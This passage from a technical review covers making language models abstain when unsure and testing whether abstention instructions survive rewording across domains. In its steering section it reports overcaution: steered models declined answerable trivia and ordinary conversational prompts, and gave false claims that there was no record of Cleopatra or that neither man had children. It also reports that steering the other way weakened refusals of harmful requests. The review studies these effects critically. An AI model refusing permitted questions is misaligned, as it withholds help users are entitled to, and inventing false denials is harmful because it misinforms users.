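
A developer can also keep the instruction and add an outside check. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compared an instruction, a gate and both together on three OpenAI models. The gate is software that combines three measures:

- how well three sampled answers agree;
- how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded;
- how many of the answer's content words appear in the supplied text.

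It blocks the answer when the average of the three falls below 0.45. It treats sensitivity to rewording, which is a weakness in a prompt, as a sign that the answer may be unreliable.

The supplied text contained the answers to ten of the 50 test questions. The model should have abstained on the other 40, because the text lacked the answer or contained conflicting sources. The table shows the share of all 50 questions on which the model gave an answer it should not have given.

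| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate failed mainly on questions with conflicting sources, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered seven of the ten. They picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words from the text, so the answers scored well on all three measures. The instruction prevented these errors, but it also made both models decline an answerable question that the gate alone let them answer.

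The paper concludes that neither mechanism is sufficient alone, but its results on the two newer models do not support this. Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for those models on these questions, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it prevented one error in 50. The gate helped more in the TruthfulQA test without supporting text, where it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstention to 100%, although software that blocked every answer would have done as well.

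These results support using a gate as a backup when a model follows instructions poorly. They provide little evidence about durability across rewordings and new domains, because the experiment used one wording of the instruction and a small set of questions written for the test.

### Steering towards abstention

Activation steering needs no instruction, so there is none to reword. Kumaran and colleagues used it to change how often Gemma abstained on factual questions. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a steering direction that would work on several kinds of question.

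They used questions about passages that lack the answer, unsolvable math problems, and questions with false premises. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations on answerable questions from those on unanswerable ones, then extracted the component shared by the three differences. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

The effect carried over to new kinds of question. TriviaQA was not used to find the direction, but adding the direction made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of the TriviaQA questions they had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same strength made them abstain on at most 13%. Abstention also rose to between 88% and 98% on subjective, ambiguous and time-dependent questions.

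But the TriviaQA questions have answers, so most of these abstentions were unnecessary. The direction also made the models decline to reply to open-ended conversational prompts, where there was no fact to be unsure about. At this strength, steering mostly made the models less likely to reply in general.

Steering even produced new false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama replied that there was no record of any such person, and the steered Gemma replied that neither man had children. Lim and colleagues counted such replies as abstentions because they reject the question, but they would misinform a user. Steering the other way, to reduce abstention, also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

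Weaker steering, applied only when a confidence score is low, might be more useful. The experiment did not test this, and it measured how often steering changed the models' behavior without checking whether their original answers were right.

### What each method costs

The table lists what each method required in these experiments. The labels column covers only the labels needed to set up each method, since measuring how well any of them works also takes labelled questions.

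| Method | Labels | Access to the model | Extra queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None | Text only | None |
| External threshold with a self-check | A few hundred graded answers | Probabilities of reply letters | Two short ones |
| External threshold with semantic entropy | Enough graded answers to set the cut-off | Text only | Several sampled answers, plus a comparison of their meanings |
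| External threshold with a probe | Graded answers | Activations | None |
| Instruction and gate | Enough to choose the cut-off | Text only | About 22 calls in total |
| Training on stated thresholds | About 2,500 graded answers | Weights | None |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 25,600 medical questions with known answers | Weights | None |
| Steering | 1,500 questions marked answerable or unanswerable | Activations while the model runs | None |

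The self-check needed few labels. When Moon calibrated it for OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, the average score was lower than that of always abstaining with 100 labels, higher with 200, and only a little higher still with 2,540. The transfer results suggest that a developer should collect those labels from the questions users ask, and collect new ones when the subject changes.

Reinforced Hesitation took 21.5 to 33 hours of training on one graphics processor for each penalty, with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models would need much more computing, and a developer would have to repeat the training after moving to a new base model. Reinforced Hesitation also proposes passing a question through several trained models, from the most cautious to the least, until one answers. On MATH, this took an average of 1.58 queries per problem and got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. The model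 trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and only 6.25% wrong with a single query, so the extra models are worthwhile only when errors do little harm.

Developers who use a commercial model through its provider usually cannot change its weights or read its activations. They can realistically use a prompt instruction, repeated sampling, or, if the provider reveals the probabilities of reply letters, a self-check. An external threshold suits them best when they can label a few hundred real questions and need to control how often the model answers. Without those labels, they have no good way to set the threshold.

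## How to test whether an instruction will last

To find out whether an instruction will last, a developer has to change both the wording and the subject in the same test. Most of the experiments described so far changed only one, so they can't show whether a paraphrase that works on trivia also works on tax questions. The design below changes both, for one model and one intended use.

Suppose the instruction is "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. Otherwise, say 'I don't know'." The developer tries eight paraphrases in four domains, with 200 questions in each. The two views imply different results.

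| What to compare | If the model applies a rule | If the model reacts to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage under the eight paraphrases | Similar within each domain | Varies widely |
| Coverage when only the threshold rises, from 75% to 90% | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Which questions the model declines | Mostly the same ones | Different ones for each paraphrase |
| Effect of a new domain | Similar for every paraphrase | Depends on the paraphrase |

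A model can do badly in a new domain on either view. If it does badly under all eight paraphrases, the cause is more likely to be poor calibration. If it does badly under only some, the wording matters. Testing only one wording cannot distinguish these cases. Most models will probably fall between the two columns, so the developer should decide in advance how much variation is acceptable.

### Writing the paraphrases

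The first step is to write down what the instruction means: how confident the model must be to answer, which cases the instruction covers and what the model should reply. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. By that standard, adding a request for brevity or leaving out the words "I don't know" changes the instruction. Rewording it as "Answer only if you are certain" also changes it, because the model must then be more confident to answer.

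The usual checks on paraphrases would miss that last change, from "75% sure" to "certain". In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted a rewording if the right answer stayed the same and no necessary information disappeared, and 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information. But changing "75% sure" to "certain" doesn't alter any right answer, only when the model should give it. A better check is to show each paraphrase to two people who have seen no results and ask them what the model should do when it is 60%, 80% or 95% sure. If they disagree about a paraphrase, the developer should drop it.

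A language model can draft the paraphrases. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) checked thousands of machine-written paraphrases by hand and found about 90% correct in one collection and 84% in another. At those rates, a set of eight would contain about one incorrect paraphrase.

People should write some of the paraphrases, because machine-written ones may be too easy. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on average, while typos and similar changes lowered it by up to 6.5. The researchers suggest that a model may standardize the language when it paraphrases, which makes the questions easier. But the paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by up to 5.7 points.

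The developer should write all the paraphrases and define success before running any tests. Otherwise it is tempting to keep only the wordings that work. Moon set the hypotheses and the cut-offs for a clear yes or no in advance and stored a hash of the plan, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. This is weaker than public registration because readers must trust Moon's account of the timing for most of the steps.

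### Choosing domains and collecting replies

One of the four domains should be the one where the developer tuned the instruction, as a reference point. The others should differ from it in the ways that users' questions might. For the phone-contract assistant, they could be obscure details of old contracts, consumer law, and a mix of complete questions and ones missing a necessary detail. Four sets of short trivia questions would be a much weaker test.

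Each domain also needs enough questions that the model gets wrong. If it would get only 20 of the 200 wrong, the share of errors it withholds has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.)

The test then requires:

- 8 paraphrases × 4 domains × 200 questions = 6,400 replies with the instruction;
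- 4 domains × 200 questions = 800 baseline replies without it;
- a forced guess after each abstention, to show whether the withheld answer was wrong.

If the model abstains on 40% of the instructed questions, the forced guesses add 2,560 replies, for a total of 9,760. Rerunning two of the paraphrases at a 90% threshold adds another 1,600 replies, plus forced guesses, and provides the comparison in the second row of the table.

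The test should use the same model settings as the product. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being tested.

A language model can grade most of the replies, but a person should grade a sample. Ten replies from each of the 32 combinations of paraphrase and domain would make 320, about as many as Moon labelled. The person should not know which paraphrase produced a reply or how the automatic grader judged it. The sample should cover every paraphrase equally because grading errors can look like sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching and similar shortcuts. The differences between templates shrank when a language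 model judged the replies.

The choice of grading model can also affect the score. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, differences between three grading models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the grading prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. A second grading model from another company is therefore worth paying for.

### What 200 questions can show

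Suppose that in one domain the model answers 30% of all 200 questions wrongly without the instruction and 20% wrongly with one of the paraphrases. Error rates among only the answered questions would be harder to compare, because the model leaves a different set of questions unanswered with each prompt.

If the two sets of replies came from different questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

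√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = √0.00185 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points.

The 95% interval for the 10-point improvement would run from about 1.6 to 18.4 points, so the instruction might be excellent or nearly useless.

The developer can do better by using the same questions in both conditions and looking at what happened to each one. Suppose the instruction prevents 25 of the 60 original errors and 5 new errors appear. Only 15% of the questions changed, and the standard error is now:

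√((0.15 − 0.10²) / 200) = √0.0007 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points.

Pairing narrows the interval to between 4.8 and 15.2 points. Some questions are hard under both prompts, and comparing each question with itself removes that shared difficulty. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance whenever scores under the two prompts are positively correlated. It would widen the interval only if questions that went wrong under one prompt were less likely than usual to go wrong under the other.

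Wang (2025) measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score, which here would be 3.2 points. Pairing may help more in this test, because one model's answers with and without an extra sentence should agree more than the answers of two different models.

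By the same arithmetic, the developer would need about 290 questions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point improvement if each condition used different questions, or about 110 if both used the same questions and the results changed as in the example. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can do this calculation before the developer spends any money.

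The targeting score needs more questions because it depends on two smaller groups. If the model withholds 70% of 60 would-be errors and 10% of 140 would-be right answers, the score is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.06. If another paraphrase scored 0.50, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Treating the 6,400 replies as independent observations would also be a mistake, because there are eight for each question, and a question that is hard under one paraphrase is usually hard under the others. If the model did the same thing under all eight paraphrases, counting the replies separately would make the standard error too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

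*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates the standard error by resampling whole questions. The developer draws 200 questions from each domain at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all eight replies to each question together. After a couple of thousand repetitions, the variation in the results gives the standard error. This also works for the false-answer rate and the targeting score, which have no simple paired formula.

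### Why more questions cannot replace more paraphrases

Suppose the share of wrong answers has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across paraphrases. The gap between the best and worst of eight paraphrases would then typically be about 23 points. If the eight are a fair sample of the wordings a developer might use, the standard error of their mean is 8/√8, or about 2.8 points. Asking more questions under the same eight paraphrases does not reduce this error.

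Messing's formula shows how the sources of error combine. In a simplified form, with N questions and V paraphrases, the variance of the overall average is:

(variance between questions)/N + (variance between paraphrases)/V + (remaining variance)/(N × V).

The remaining variance includes cases where a paraphrase helps on one question and hurts on another. The table uses invented but plausible values of 0.10, 0.0064 (the square of 8 percentage points) and 0.05.

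| Questions | Paraphrases | Replies | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 8.0 points |
| 800 | 8 | 6,400 | 3.1 points |
| 1,600 | 8 | 12,800 | 2.9 points |
| 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 2.3 points |

Testing only one paraphrase leaves an error of 8 points even with 6,400 questions, and the usual error bar would not show it. Doubling the number of paraphrases from 8 to 16 reduces the error much more than doubling the number of questions.

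Even eight paraphrases give only a rough measure of the spread. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the true one could be from about 5 to 16, assuming a normal distribution. With three paraphrases, the range would be roughly 4 to 50. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise notes that three phrasings of a grading instruction gave an imprecise estimate.

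Wording may matter less than in this example. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the models' average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four prompt variants, and adding questions was a better first step than adding variants. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out how much wording matters. With 30 questions per domain, testing all eight paraphrases would take 960 replies.

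### What to report

If the eight paraphrases are typical, their average result is the best estimate of how an untested rewording would perform. It should be reported with an interval that accounts for the variation between paraphrases.

The worst paraphrase shows how much an innocent edit could hurt, but it exaggerates the problem. If all eight paraphrases were equally good and each score had an error of 3 points, chance alone would still make the worst look about 4 points below average and the best about 4 points above. Retesting both on new questions corrects this.

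A test should report the result for the worst domain separately, because developers can rewrite a prompt but can't control what users ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An error bar can cover other questions about consumer law, but not a fifth domain, because the developer picked the four tested domains by hand.

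Testing wording and domain separately would miss the interaction between them. Suppose paraphrase A cuts wrong answers by 12 points in the original domain and 10 in law, while paraphrase B cuts them by 11 and 1. The reduction is 2 points smaller in law for A and 10 points smaller for B, and the 8-point difference is the interaction. A developer who tested only in the original domain would have thought the two paraphrases about equally good.

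Such differences are noisy. If the paired comparison of A with B has a standard error of 2.6 points in each domain, the standard error of the interaction is 3.7 points, so an interaction of 8 points is only just convincing. Eight paraphrases and four domains allow 168 such comparisons, and about eight of them would look significant at the 5% level even if no interaction existed. The developer should either name the comparisons of interest in advance or correct for all of them, as *evalci* does for comparisons between models.

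Showing that two wordings are equivalent takes more than failing to find a difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets margins in advance and requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall inside them. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and two paraphrases have the same error rate, but on 15% of questions only one of them produces an error. The 95% interval is about 5.4 points either way with 200 questions, which is too wide to claim equivalence, but narrows to about 2.7 with all 800, which is enough.

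In the same work, the researchers run a null test by comparing two samples from one unchanged model. For a prompt instruction, the developer would run one paraphrase twice. If the two runs differ as much as two paraphrases do, the apparent effect of wording is only random variation.

The results should include both coverage and the targeting score for every combination of paraphrase and domain, because a model that always abstained would have perfectly stable coverage.

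### Summary scores from multi-prompt evaluation

Multi-prompt evaluation tests a model with many wordings of one instruction. Mizrahi and colleagues argued for it in 2024, when most benchmarks used a single instruction for each task. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with 175 to 240 checked paraphrases per task in the main experiment, for about 6.5 million test cases. The same model could come first under one paraphrase and last under another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered accuracy by an average of 28 points for one version of Google's Flan-T5 and raised it by 46 for a larger version.

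They proposed different scores for different purposes. The maximum over paraphrases suits a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it. They advise confirming that choice on new examples. The average suits someone judging a model's robustness. A combined score multiplies the maximum by 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average. A model whose best paraphrase scores 80% and whose average is 60% gets 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. A model with a best of 74% and an average of 72% gets 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73, so it ranks higher despite its lower maximum.

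These scores work only for measures where higher is better, so they don't suit coverage. A developer could apply them to the targeting score or to points under the scoring rule instead. If people will edit an instruction over time, its average and worst-case scores matter more than its maximum.

Later studies look at individual questions. Romanou and colleagues measured how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the difficulty of the questions and how much came from changes to the prompt, which included typos as well as paraphrases. For some models, the prompt changes accounted for up to half of the variation. That is an upper bound, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate out random variation. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variability on individual examples depended on which phrasing was paired with which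 example, so few phrasings were consistently best or worst.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measure the share of wordings under which a model gets each question right. They then calculate the chance that the model succeeds on at least one of five wordings (Access@5) and on all five (Reliable@5).

Suppose one model has an 80% chance of success on every question, whatever the wording, while another always succeeds on 80% of the questions and never on the rest. Both average 80%, but the first succeeds all five times on only 33% of questions (0.8⁵), compared with 80% for the second. Among 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time.

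Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and kept the instructions fixed, but the same calculation works for paraphrased instructions. A model would succeed on a question by giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. If it succeeds under six of eight paraphrases of the instruction, then 6 of the 56 possible sets of five paraphrases contain no failure, so its Reliable@5 on that question is 11%.

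They also found that in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two wordings produced different results more often than two samples of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, the correctness of Qwen3 8B's answers changed in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings and 6.6% of comparisons between repeats. Repeating one prompt many times is therefore a poor substitute for testing paraphrases of it.

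### Methods for making a model less sensitive to prompts

If the test shows that wording matters, the developer may want to make the model less sensitive to it. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared four methods for doing this against ordinary prompting with two worked examples. They tested eight open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied punctuation, spacing, capital letters and option labels, but did not paraphrase the instructions.

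Batch Calibration measures a model's bias toward each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts that bias. It significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats on six of the eight models. Template Ensembles, which average the answer probabilities over several formats, did so on four but lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on varied formats gave the highest accuracy but narrowed the gap on only one model and widened it on another. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding, which penalizes answers that change when random words in the input change, ranked last overall.

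The researchers then tested some of the methods under distribution shift, where the test data differ from what a method assumes or has seen. When one answer was correct 90% of the time, Batch Calibration degraded most, because it implicitly assumes the answers are about equally common. New combinations of familiar formatting made little difference to the fine-tuned models, but models fine-tuned on data from another domain were less accurate than ordinary prompting.

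The study measured accuracy, not hallucination, and the models had no option to abstain, so its results are only a guide to what might work. The failure of Batch Calibration is a useful warning, though, because the right share of abstentions also changes between domains. A method that pushed a model towards abstaining half the time would make it withhold correct answers in any domain where it could answer most questions correctly.

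GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were much less sensitive, with average gaps of 3.2 and 4.5 points on ten of the tasks, though the gap reached 8 to 10 points on some. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the averages to 1.8 and 2.8. A developer could likewise run several paraphrases of an abstention instruction and have the system abstain when most of them produce "I don't know". Eight paraphrases would require eight queries per question.

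Training has made only modest progress since then. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four small open models on many phrasings of 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from new tasks. Under every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst phrasing. The simplest method, using one phrasing in each training batch, usually matched or beat methods with an added objective. One such objective, which rewards a model for giving the same output under different phrasings, worked on the training tasks for some models but did not carry over to new tasks.

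Sadrieh's other study had more success by changing how training combines the updates from different phrasings. This change nearly halved the variance on individual examples when all of a model's weights were trained, with little loss of accuracy. Like the 2025 comparison, these two studies did not measure hallucination.
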